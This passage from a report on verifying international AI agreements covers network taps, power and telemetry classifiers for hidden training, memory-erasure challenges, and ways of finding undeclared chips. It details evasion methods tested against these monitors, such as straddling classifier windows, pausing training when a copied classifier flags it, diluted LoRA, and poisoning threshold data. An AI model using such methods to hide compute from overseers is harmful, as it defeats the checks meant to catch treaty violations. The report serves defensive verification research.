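Inference consists of many short jobs, and the Verifier can repeat any of them separately. A training run is a single job that may last for months, so the Verifier still needs snapshots and transcripts like those in Shavit's scheme to repeat part of it.

Taps on the outside link also reveal less about training. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results with one another, so Cankaya would put the taps around the entire cluster. Those taps record the training data that enters and the weights that come out months later, but repeating all the computation in between would take more computing power than the Verifier could spare.

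The alternative is to put taps on the much faster connections inside the data centre. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* concludes that these would probably have to record random samples instead of all the traffic, and estimates their cost at 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the data centre's total cost. Amodo is investigating whether passive splitters work reliably at these speeds.

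Exact arithmetic carries over only partly to training, because backpropagation software uses atomic additions more often. Repeatable alternatives exist, and Cankaya reports that leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce. Gensyn's OPEN-1B shows that training steps can be replayed exactly for a small model. *AViD Workshop 2026* still lists training verification as a direction for future research.

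Reinforcement learning may benefit most from the progress on inference. If the developer records the seeds and batch sizes, exactly replaying a random sample of the training examples could confirm that they came from the model. But these examples may pass directly from the chips that generate them to the chips that train on them. A tap on the outside link would then miss them, so the developer would have to run the two groups of chips as separate pods with a tap between them.

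### Encrypted traffic

AI services encrypt the traffic between their users and the data centre. In the simplest version of the gateway design, a computer at the entrance decrypts each request, and the gateway hashes the decrypted text before it reaches the AI chips. This version suits many commercial data centres, where traffic inside the building is often unencrypted.

Network taps that need to read unencrypted traffic conflict with the precautions needed against foreign intelligence services. A data centre built to resist those services may also encrypt its internal traffic, so that a spy who reaches one cable cannot read the data. Removing this encryption to verify a treaty would make the model weights easier to steal, and the unencrypted data would pass through a device that the rival government had helped to build.

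The gateway can hash encrypted traffic instead. The Prover then stores the encryption keys with its records and gives them to the auditing cluster if the Verifier chooses those hashes. By then the keys are no longer in use, so a leak would not expose current traffic. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* also relies on hashes of encrypted traffic.

However, encrypted data looks random, and a Prover who can choose the keys freely may be able to hide messages in it. Fixed rules for generating keys would prevent this but could make the keys predictable to an attacker. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* suggests generating the keys jointly, like the warden's random numbers. The Verifier's device would then help generate the keys that protect the Prover's traffic, so the Prover would need to be sure that the device could not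 store or transmit them.

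## Power measurements and memory tests

Taps and replays can confirm that a data centre did the work it declared. Compute accounting also has to rule out undeclared work on the same chips, such as training a forbidden model at night or on an honest AI service's spare capacity. Baker and colleagues proposed their sensor layer partly for this purpose.

In 2026, some researchers measured chips' electricity use to look for signs of undeclared work. Others tried to fill or erase the chips' memory so that a hidden job would have nowhere to keep its data.

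### How electricity use reflects the work

Calculations switch transistors inside a chip, and each switch uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a chip's power draw as

P = rF + P₀,

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy each operation takes, and *P₀* is the power that goes to everything else, such as cooling and idle circuits. If *r* and *P₀* were constant, an electricity meter could count operations. But both vary, and the Prover can influence them.

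A chip's power use over time reveals what kind of work it is doing. In training, backpropagation takes about twice as much computation as running the examples through the model. The weight update that follows mostly moves data to and from memory, so power draw briefly dips. When many chips train together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the whole data centre's power draw rises and falls at the same rate.

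Inference does not involve backpropagation or weight updates. Processing a user's prompt uses the arithmetic circuits heavily, while generating the answer depends mainly on memory speed. Requests constantly join and leave the batch, so the power draw has no steady rhythm.

A power meter does not record weights, training data or users' questions, and *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this coarseness as a possible advantage in international agreements, where governments worry most about leaks. That advantage shrinks as sensors improve. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, cite attacks that used physical traces to recover the design and weights of neural networks and the text users typed. A treaty would therefore have to limit how fast the sensors measure and where inspectors may put them. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector lost little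 accuracy when they kept only one in 256 of its readings, so a Verifier may not need the fastest instruments.

### Readings from the chip itself

AI chips already measure their own power draw, temperature and activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026), Rahman and Tajdari tested whether these readings, called telemetry, are enough to recognise training. They recorded nine readings a second on nine types of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop model to the B200, in machines with up to eight chips. Collecting the readings does not measurably slow the chip, whereas a more detailed monitoring method that they cite makes programs take at least 13 times as long to run.

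The researchers' 1,404 runs included AI training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They used recordings of these runs to train a classifier, a program that sorts recordings into categories. It classified 98.2 per cent of the whole collection correctly. It recognised 98.9 per cent of AI training and mistook 3.06 per cent of other work for training.

Almost half of the training runs were disguised. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised ways to evade the classifier, then retrained it on the results. Some disguises slowed the chip down or imitated mining. Others mixed a few training steps into a large amount of inference. In the first round, the original classifier detected between 6 and 96 per cent of the disguised runs, depending on the method. After being retrained on enough examples, it detected an average of 95.2 per cent of training under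 disguises not included in those examples, excluding disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier.

In the last round, the evader could examine the classifier, which analysed windows of at least five seconds. In one method, the evader placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two windows, so that training filled less than half of each. In another, it ran a copy of the classifier and paused training whenever the copy's output pointed to training. These methods escaped detection up to 94 per cent of the time. After retraining on some of them, the classifier caught 43 to 87 per cent of the rest.

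The hardest disguise to detect mixed inference with training steps that used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of extra weights. Adapting an existing model in this way could matter for a ban on particular capabilities, but it is a poor substitute for training a new frontier model. When the evader spread training over several chips, the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of it, because the traffic between chips provided more evidence.

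These results assume that the readings are genuine. Under a treaty, the Prover's software would collect them, so the Prover could fake the numbers or replay a recording of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari's approach would need a tamper-resistant path from the sensors, signatures on the readings, and proof that the monitoring program is the agreed one. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the secure sensor paths and monitoring software do not exist yet.

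### A probe around the power cable

A Verifier can avoid relying on the chip's own readings by clamping a sensor around its power cables, ideally inside a tamper-proof housing. Gargiulo and Kulp did this with one NVIDIA H200 in a study published in September. Their probe, a flexible coil that senses the magnetic field around the cables, took 10 million readings a second. They recorded the chip running 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI, for five seconds at a time.

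From 930 honest recordings, their classifier learned to distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. They then made 680 recordings of training in disguise, using four methods:

- splitting the weight update into small pieces;
- slowing the chip down;
- mixing training with decoy inference;
- diluted LoRA.

A classifier trained on three of these methods caught at least 99 per cent of training disguised by the fourth, except when the fourth was diluted LoRA, where it caught only 48 to 88 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for the short power dip during a weight update, which raised detection to between 98 and 100 per cent. They chose the rule's threshold so that it would not misclassify any honest recording. An evader who knew about the rule might be able to blur the dip.

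The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. That slowdown would hurt a company competing for customers, but a state determined to train a forbidden model could use more chips or wait longer.

### Looking for anything undeclared

Both classifiers had to learn what forbidden work looks like, so they can miss work that is disguised in a new way. The alternative is to record signatures of permitted jobs and flag anything else, as MIRI's survey suggested. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this idea in November, also with a current probe on one H200.

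The declaration covered three activities: reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. Kimpson fitted a model only to recordings of these activities. The model scores how unusual each five-second window looks. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 5 per cent of a second set of honest recordings exceeded.

The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In one of these, training ran alongside the declared inference and used the capacity it left spare. The method raised false alarms in 0.6 per cent of new windows of text generation and 0.1 per cent of idle ones. When Kimpson ran it as a continuous monitor that needed three suspicious windows out of five to raise an alarm, it caught all 188 short episodes of training hidden in a day of recordings, typically after three seconds. It raised one false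 alarm in 8.8 hours.

However, more than eight of those hours were idle time. The monitor covered less than half an hour of honest text generation, which is too little to establish a false-alarm rate. The model had only 168 million weights, and the tests did not include diluted LoRA or an evader who adapted to the detector.

Kimpson's most important findings concern mistakes in the recordings of permitted work. If inspectors leave idle time out of all the recordings, the monitor sounds an alarm for 99.97 per cent of it, so they will soon notice the mistake. But if idle time is missing only from the recordings used to fit the model, and is present in those used to set the threshold, its high scores raise the threshold above the scores for training. In this case, the monitor missed all 188 episodes of training and raised no false alarms.

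A Prover could cause the same silent failure on purpose. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold hid a run in which training and inference shared the chip freely. Inspectors can test their monitor by running a training job that both sides know about. This test would expose the mistake with idle time, but the sabotaged monitor still detected ordinary training and would have passed. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the original recordings and test the monitor with training that closely resembles permitted work.

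### The power draw of a whole data centre

A single meter on the cable supplying a rack or building would be easier to install than a probe on every chip, but it would blend the signals of individual chips. In October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* whether training would still be recognisable in the combined signal.

Kimpson and colleagues looked for the roughly once-a-second rhythm in power use that chips produce when they train together. The frequency drifts because a hot chip or a congested cable can slow down the whole run, and tests for one fixed frequency then miss it. They therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that tracks a signal as its frequency changes. The method needs a power meter that takes at least two readings a second. In five-minute windows, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised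 training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

Extreme variation in the amount of work per training step was the only one of eight disguises to defeat the method. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of windows, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs, with false alarms in 0.1 per cent of honest ones. The disguise did not slow the chips, but it made learning less efficient. In small experiments, the developer needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train an equally good model. This roughly two- to fourfold increase is a real deterrent, though far below the hundredfold increase that Scher and Thiergart hoped for.

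Kimpson and colleagues tested this only in simulation, taking their model of training from a study of electricity grids and designing the model of inference themselves. One job accounts for 90 per cent of the simulated building's peak power, which matches a case where a large training run has replaced an AI service. A small training run hidden beside a large service would produce a weaker power signal. The meter also detects any other work whose power use has a similar rhythm.

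The four experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Chips and sensor | Undisguised work | Disguised training | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of chip, up to eight together; built-in sensors, 1 reading a second | 97.6% accuracy on unfamiliar workloads | 95.2% caught on average; 43–87% if the evader knows the classifier | 3.06% of other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200; current probe, 10 million readings a second | 97% accuracy | At least 99% caught for three methods; 48–88% for diluted LoRA, or 98–100% with the extra rule | Part of the 3% overall error |
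| Kimpson | One H200; current probe, 200,000 readings a second | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | At least 99.9% flagged for five methods, not including diluted LoRA | 0.6% of windows generating text; 0.1% of idle windows |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre; one power meter, 20 readings a second | At least 96% of training caught | As little as 27% of windows, but at least 87% of runs over a day | 1% of windows; 0.1% of runs over a day |

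The evidence from real hardware covers only one to eight chips, and the evidence about whole data centres comes from a model. None of these studies measured a real training run on thousands of chips, disguised or not.

### What a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means

A detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate will raise about 100 false alarms over 10,000 windows of honest work. A single meter produces that many windows in 35 days if each window lasts five minutes, or in 14 hours if each lasts five seconds.

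Suppose that the Prover also trained a forbidden model during ten other windows, and that the detector catches 96 per cent of such windows. It will raise about 110 alarms in total, of which nine or ten are real. An inspector who investigates one alarm therefore has about a 9 per cent chance of finding a violation. This chance falls as violations become rarer.

Waiting for several suspicious windows before raising an alarm reduces false alarms. If false alarms were independent, three or more in a group of five would occur only about once in 100,000 groups. In practice they cluster, because an unusual but honest job looks unusual in every window. A false-alarm rate measured on one set of workloads may therefore be worthless for another. Kimpson saw an extreme case when applying Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to the new recordings. The version trained on disguises caught every run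 in which training and inference shared the chip, but it also mistook all of the honest prompt reading for training. The version trained without them misjudged only 2.4 per cent of the prompt reading, but missed one of the shared runs completely.

The number of false alarms also grows with the size of the data centre. At the rate in Kimpson's test, one per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but does not prove a violation. That comparison works only if alarms are rare enough to investigate, so inspectors would probably need to combine readings from many chips before acting on them.

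### Hiding work within an honest electricity bill

In compute accounting, the Verifier wants to recognise training and also to know how much undeclared work of any kind the chips could have done. Total energy use seems a natural measure of that work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* shows how much work a cheat could still hide from a Verifier who relies on it.

The energy per operation depends on things a meter cannot see. Less precise number formats need less energy. So do some data: multiplying by zero switches fewer transistors than multiplying by constantly changing numbers. In tests on an NVIDIA A100, the energy for the same 16-bit calculation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, mostly because of the data. A Prover could do its declared work at the low end of this range, let the Verifier assume the high end, and spend the difference on something else:

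hidden operations ≤ [(*r*_high − *r*_low) × declared operations + *E*] / *r*_hidden.

Here *E* is the uncertainty in the energy used by overheads such as cooling and idling, and *r*_hidden is the energy per hidden operation, which can be as low as 0.51 picojoules in an 8-bit format. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

The worst case occurs when the declared work takes up 42 per cent of the chip's capacity. The meter reading is then consistent with hidden work of up to 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work could use 8-bit operations, which the chip performs twice as fast as those in the declared format. This theoretical maximum assumes that the hidden operations only multiply zeros, which would be useless. In an actual test, two runs consumed the same energy although one did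 hidden work equal to 0.41 times the chip's capacity. That hidden work was not useful training either, but the test confirms that an energy total matching the declared work is only weak evidence that nothing was hidden.

The Verifier can narrow the gap by repeating the declared work and measuring the energy itself. This would reduce the maximum from 1.16 to 0.34, but only if the Verifier knew how fast the Prover's chip had been running. No available method can determine that speed if the Prover doesn't cooperate, and without it the maximum stays near 1. The maximum falls to 0.059 if we also assume that the hidden work resembles one of two realistic AI calculations and that the chip stays warm and loaded throughout.

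In a data centre with 100,000 chips, even a fraction of 0.059 would equal the full capacity of 5,900 chips, while a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days needs only a few hundred modern ones. The measurements come from one type of chip, and nobody has worked out the limit for many chips that share power and cooling. Total energy could at best support other evidence when checking the strict limits in MIRI's draft treaty. It is more useful for detecting a violation that would take up a large part of the data centre.

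### Leaving no room in memory

A hidden job also needs memory for its weights. Suppose a chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, like the H200, and the declared model and its working data take up 100. The Verifier could make the Prover fill the other 41 gigabytes with random numbers and ask for some of them at unpredictable moments. A secret model with 30 billion weights at two bytes each would need 60 gigabytes, so the Prover would have to overwrite some of the random numbers and could no longer return every number the Verifier might ask for.

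At the AViD workshop in May 2026, Mauricio Baker proposed using such challenges, or cryptographic proofs that a data centre has erased its memory, as a foundation for verifying what its chips are doing. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, this is attractive because nobody would have to replace or modify the data centre's hardware. This would save time and money, and the Prover would not have to let a rival's devices into its servers.

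Both versions depend on timing. A dishonest Prover could keep the random numbers on another machine, or delete them and calculate them again when asked. The Verifier therefore accepts only answers that arrive too quickly for either trick. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a challenge for chips that continue working. A block of known data stays in the chip's fast memory, and at random times the chip must use it in many simultaneous, memory-intensive calculations. The timing is meaningful only if the block stays there. Kimpson and colleagues object that such challenges run on the Prover's hardware, which the Verifier does not trust.

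### Proving that memory is empty

Erasure tests interrupt normal work because the Prover must overwrite all memory with the Verifier's numbers, answer questions about them, and then reload its declared software and models. If taps record everything that enters afterwards, nothing undeclared should remain.

Repeated erasure would be especially disruptive to a hidden training run, which has to preserve its weights until it finishes. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10,000 chips 2.9 days. If the Verifier required an erasure every two days, the run would lose its progress before it finished, unless the Prover could smuggle the weights out before the erasure and back in afterward.

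Amodo Design has begun to test how quickly this could work, as samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes*. Sending the random numbers over a network would be slow, at two to three hours for a rack with 500 terabytes of storage. Amodo's engineers instead send a short seed, from which the machine calculates the rest. Each number depends on several earlier ones:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ)).

*H* is a hash function, *L(n)* is the number stored at position *n*, *p₁* to *pₖ* are the earlier positions that *L(n)* depends on, and ‖ means joining the values. The Verifier can calculate in advance the few numbers it will ask for, so it does not need a copy of the whole memory.

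The engineers assume that an answer must arrive within one millisecond. Their server's main processor can calculate 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 in a millisecond, so they store only numbers that would take at least 65,536 hashes to recalculate. They use a different hash function for the AI chip's memory so that neither processor can easily be used to help the other cheat.

A millisecond is far longer than the roughly 100 nanoseconds needed to read memory. It is also long enough to fetch an answer from another machine in the same building, or even from one 100 kilometres away over optical fibre. The Verifier would therefore have to test all connected machines at the same time and cut them off from everything else. An outside computer that could hash much faster would also invalidate the calculation.

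The first test used a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer. The program erased more than 1,900 megabytes of its 2 gigabytes of memory, along with an attached drive. The engineers then measured the method on a server with H200 chips. The simplest version would take about 61 hours to erase 130 gibibytes, because the machine has to calculate roughly 2,000 numbers for each one it keeps. Dividing the memory into many small sections made this much faster. The engineers estimate that erasing the memory of one server tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, but they have not tried it. samdorey also corrected the first published results, which had left out part of the security requirement.

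The 43-minute estimate excludes disks. A one-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill because its write speed fell sharply once its fast cache was full, and the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours. If erasures happened every two days, they would take up 1.5 per cent of the chips' time at 43 minutes each and half of it at 24 hours each. Amodo is considering writing to several disks in parallel or keeping storage away from the chips.

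The test can't cover all of a computer's memory, because the operating system needed to run it takes up some of that memory. Amodo hopes to keep the untested portion below one gibibyte per machine. At that limit, 200 machines could together preserve more than 200 gigabytes, enough for a model with 100 billion weights. Network switches also have memory, and the engineers have not yet worked out how to erase it.

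A memory test also doesn't reveal a hidden job that needs almost no memory of its own. A Prover could use the approved model to answer undeclared requests, since its weights are already loaded. LoRA also adds relatively few weights, so the disguise that was hardest to detect with power sensors might fit in the memory that the test leaves free.

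## Finding undeclared data centres and chips

Taps, replays, power meters and memory tests work only in buildings the Verifier knows about. The system is therefore only as good as the search for unknown buildings, under Baker and colleagues' weakest-part rule.

Even a small share of the world's chips would be enough to violate an agreement. The research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. If governments monitored 99 per cent of them, the other 202,000 could complete about six training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP every 90 days, at the speed assumed in earlier examples.

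### Ten methods in three groups

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) compared ten ways to detect unauthorised training and data centres in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They drew on arms control, earlier research and informal interviews with experts, and did not claim the list was complete.

Methods for finding undeclared data centres and chips fall into three groups, according to whose cooperation they need. "National technical means", a term from arms control, are methods a state can use without the other side's permission. Access-dependent methods require the host country to admit inspectors. Hardware-dependent methods require an agreement with the countries that make advanced chips.

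| Group | Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Satellite and aerial images | Large buildings, cooling equipment, heat | Misses sites that are underground or look ordinary |
| | Whistleblowers | Whatever insiders know | Fear of retaliation; false or partial reports |
| | Energy monitoring | Large, unexplained power use | Unproven for AI; data are hard to get |
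| | Customs data | Imports beyond declared needs | Misses chips made at home |
| | Financial intelligence | Large hardware purchases | Many purchases have lawful explanations |
| Access-dependent | Data centre inspections | Number and type of chips, signs of tampering | The host may have time to prepare |
| | Chip factory inspections | Output and design of new chips | Needs rare expertise; exposes trade secrets |
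| | Inspections of AI developers | Unauthorised code or training | Software is easy to change or hide |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking | Chips that leave their declared place | Covers only new chips |
| | Reports from the chip itself | Forbidden uses | Covers only new chips; false alarms |

States already use most of the national technical means for other purposes. Wasil and colleagues thought that inspections mainly needed agreed standards, and that the two hardware methods needed more research. Chip-based reporting has a commercial precedent, though, in NVIDIA graphics cards whose built-in software recognised a type of cryptocurrency mining.

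Wasil and colleagues expected the methods to cover one another's weaknesses. For example, unusual power use might reveal a building that satellites had missed, and customs records might show chips arriving nearby. This works well for large sites. But a small site has less cooling equipment, uses less power, needs fewer imports and employs fewer potential whistleblowers, so all the national technical means are less likely to detect it.

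### What existing proposals neglect

*How to Catch a GPU* (Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, Existential Risk Observatory, July 2026) starts from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. This requires governments to stop misuse of the chips they monitor, ensure new chips go only to monitored sites, and find existing chips outside those sites.

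Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight published proposals by these tasks. The proposals included the reviews by Baker, Harack, Scher and Wasil and their colleagues. They found 15 kinds of policy for controlling monitored chips, 11 for controlling new ones and only eight for finding hidden ones. Two of the proposals had no method for finding hidden chips. Counting policies is a crude way to measure attention, but RAND's list of technical problems has the same gap.

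They also asked how little computing a violation can require before each policy stops working, which they call the policy's "enforcement breaking point". As that amount shrinks, monitoring known chips and tracking new ones become more expensive but remain possible, while finding hidden sites eventually becomes infeasible. This comparison assumes that governments carry out the first two tasks successfully, and it leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's work. It also covers only specialised AI chips, not the graphics chips in home computers.

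### Satellite images and electricity records

A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building that size. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

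Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2025 experiment in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The limit of 10,000 chips is therefore based on one small, public study.

Wasil and colleagues considered infrared images particularly promising because heat is difficult to mask, but thermal cameras vary greatly in resolution. The one on the Landsat-8 satellite has a resolution of 100 metres (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*), so a building of 2,000 square metres would fill only a fifth of one pixel. A newer commercial satellite, HotSat-2, can distinguish details of 3.5 metres. Even a sharp image shows only that a building is warm, so it may not distinguish a data centre from a factory.

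Electricity records could narrow the search, because data centres draw a large, steady load. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is few enough to investigate one by one. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the power used by about 100 H100s. An undeclared site might not be labelled as a data centre, and millions of mid-sized commercial customers have loads of that size. Some large users, such as cryptocurrency mines, also resemble data centres. The United States alone has 137 identified mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts.

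The Verifier would need a utility's cooperation to see its electricity records, or would have to steal them. The records also cover only power from the grid.

### Counting chips

Chips are easier to track during production than afterwards. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the final assembly. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new AI chip through these companies, or halt production if tracking failed. They think a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complex.

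But a register that records chips as they leave the factory would miss every chip sold before the register began. Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that hold only 15 per cent of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a thorough search would find more. Of the 4.5 million chips it did not trace to an owner, it attributed about 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that around a million chips would stay unaccounted for after further research. If all of them were H100s in one place, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days.

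States could require owners to declare their older chips, and then compare the totals with sales records. Suppose manufacturers delivered a million chips to a country and its owners declare 970,000. The other 30,000 may have broken, been resold abroad or been moved to a secret site. Those 30,000 chips would be almost enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so the Verifier could not dismiss the gap as a bookkeeping error. An honest owner who threw away broken chips before the treaty could not prove it.

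Experience with export controls shows how many chips can go missing. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, yet tens of thousands evade the controls every year, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China. At $30,000 each, a billion dollars would buy about 33,000 H100s.

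Such cases also show that investigators can uncover smuggling, often with help from insiders. A bill that passed the US Senate would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. That reward would work less well under a treaty if the smuggler were a government that did not pay fines.

### Timing a chip's reply

A location check uses the timed, signed messages from MIRI's survey to show whether a registered chip is still roughly where its owner says. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond through empty space, and about 200 in optical fibre, because glass slows it down. The time a chip takes to answer a trusted "landmark" server limits its distance from that server:

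distance ≤ speed of light × (reply time − signing time) / 2.

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur owns the chip and signing takes almost no time. If a server in that city receives the chip's reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server, or 400 if the signal travelled through fibre. Beijing is about 4,300 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 29 milliseconds, or 43 through fibre.

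An owner can delay a chip's reply to a server but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server, unless someone has extracted the chip's secret key. A slow reply may mean only that the network is busy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes using a dozen or more servers to narrow down the chip's location.

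Satellite navigation would locate chips more precisely than a timing check, but its signals are too weak to reach chips inside a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. A timing check also needs no new hardware on chips that can already sign messages. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

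This precision suits export controls, where officials mainly want to know which country a chip is in. A treaty Verifier might need to know whether the chip is in a declared data centre or in another building 20 kilometres away. That distance adds only 0.13 milliseconds to a reply at the speed of light, so an uncertainty of one millisecond in the signing time would hide the difference. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports one alternative, in which neighbouring systems confirm that they are still together. This would reveal less about their location, but would not detect whether the whole group had been moved.

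The chips in a hidden data centre might also never respond. The Verifier would learn which registered chips had stopped responding, but not where they were. Chips in transit or storage also don't respond, for legitimate reasons, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using video checks and visits to verify them. A treaty would therefore need to set a deadline for explaining why a chip isn't responding.

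### Products and laws at the end of 2026

NVIDIA offers a version of this check in Fleet Intelligence, software it introduced in December 2025. The software estimates a chip's location from its communication with NVIDIA's servers, about as precisely as other internet services do, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. NVIDIA planned to offer the feature first on its Blackwell chips, which have better attestation than older generations.

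Use of the software was originally voluntary, but on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require it for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the data would support audits by the US Commerce Department. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software now covers more than 100,000 chips, which is about half a per cent of Epoch AI's total. NVIDIA also plans physical inspections, but has not disclosed any penalties for refusing the software.

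The main American bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, had not become law by early December 2026. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

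The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require a reliable way of verifying whether exported chips have reached forbidden destinations. It would accept site audits and company certifications as well as timing checks. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, judged timing checks the cheapest option.

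Reports conflict on whether industry could meet the requirements. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a member of Congress who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not confirm his account. NVIDIA later decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes Foster's account more plausible, at least for customers who cooperate.

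None of this amounts to treaty verification. The text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so a Chinese Verifier would learn nothing from it about data centres in the United States. China would also have little reason to trust location reports that pass through an American company's servers. The bill would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to confirm a licence before connecting.

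### Visiting a suspect site

If satellites, records or an informant point to a building, the Verifier still has to look inside. This is simpler than inspecting a declared data centre, because inspectors don't have to examine the code. Where all large groups of AI chips must be declared, finding an undeclared one is enough to prove a violation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for "challenge inspections", which a member can request at short notice when it suspects a violation. Wasil and colleagues suggest the same for data centres. Short notice matters because servers are easier to move than a chemical plant. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) criticises the bill for allowing "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or unannounced. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection rests on the same reasoning as Shavit's random choice of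 chips.

Arms-control treaties often limit the number of inspections, so inspectors can visit only a few buildings. New START, for example, allowed 18 inspections a year. If 180 buildings looked equally suspicious and one held the chips, 18 visits would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. A few good tips may therefore be more useful than many weak alarms. Some suspect buildings will also be military sites that a state wants to keep closed for reasons other than hiding chips.

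### Data centres under water

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could secretly run 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Such a cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts. By comparison, an underwater module that Microsoft tested off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 used 0.24 megawatts and had no AI chips. A newer facility near Shanghai, which is only partly submerged, was operating at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

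Power and cooling would be manageable, according to Teague and colleagues. Maintenance would be the main obstacle, because technicians regularly have to clean or replace network connections by hand during large training runs. Fewer than 1 per cent of the servers in Microsoft's sealed module failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, but this is weak evidence about the reliability of the far denser network a training cluster needs. A state could install many spare parts, but only at great cost and with long delays.

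A finished underwater cluster would be hard to find. Its heat would rarely show at the surface, and satellites could not image the equipment. Teague and colleagues roughly estimate that microphones could detect the sound of its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but ships and wind farms make similar sounds. The microphones would usually have to be inside the suspected state's territorial waters, so a treaty would have to permit them.

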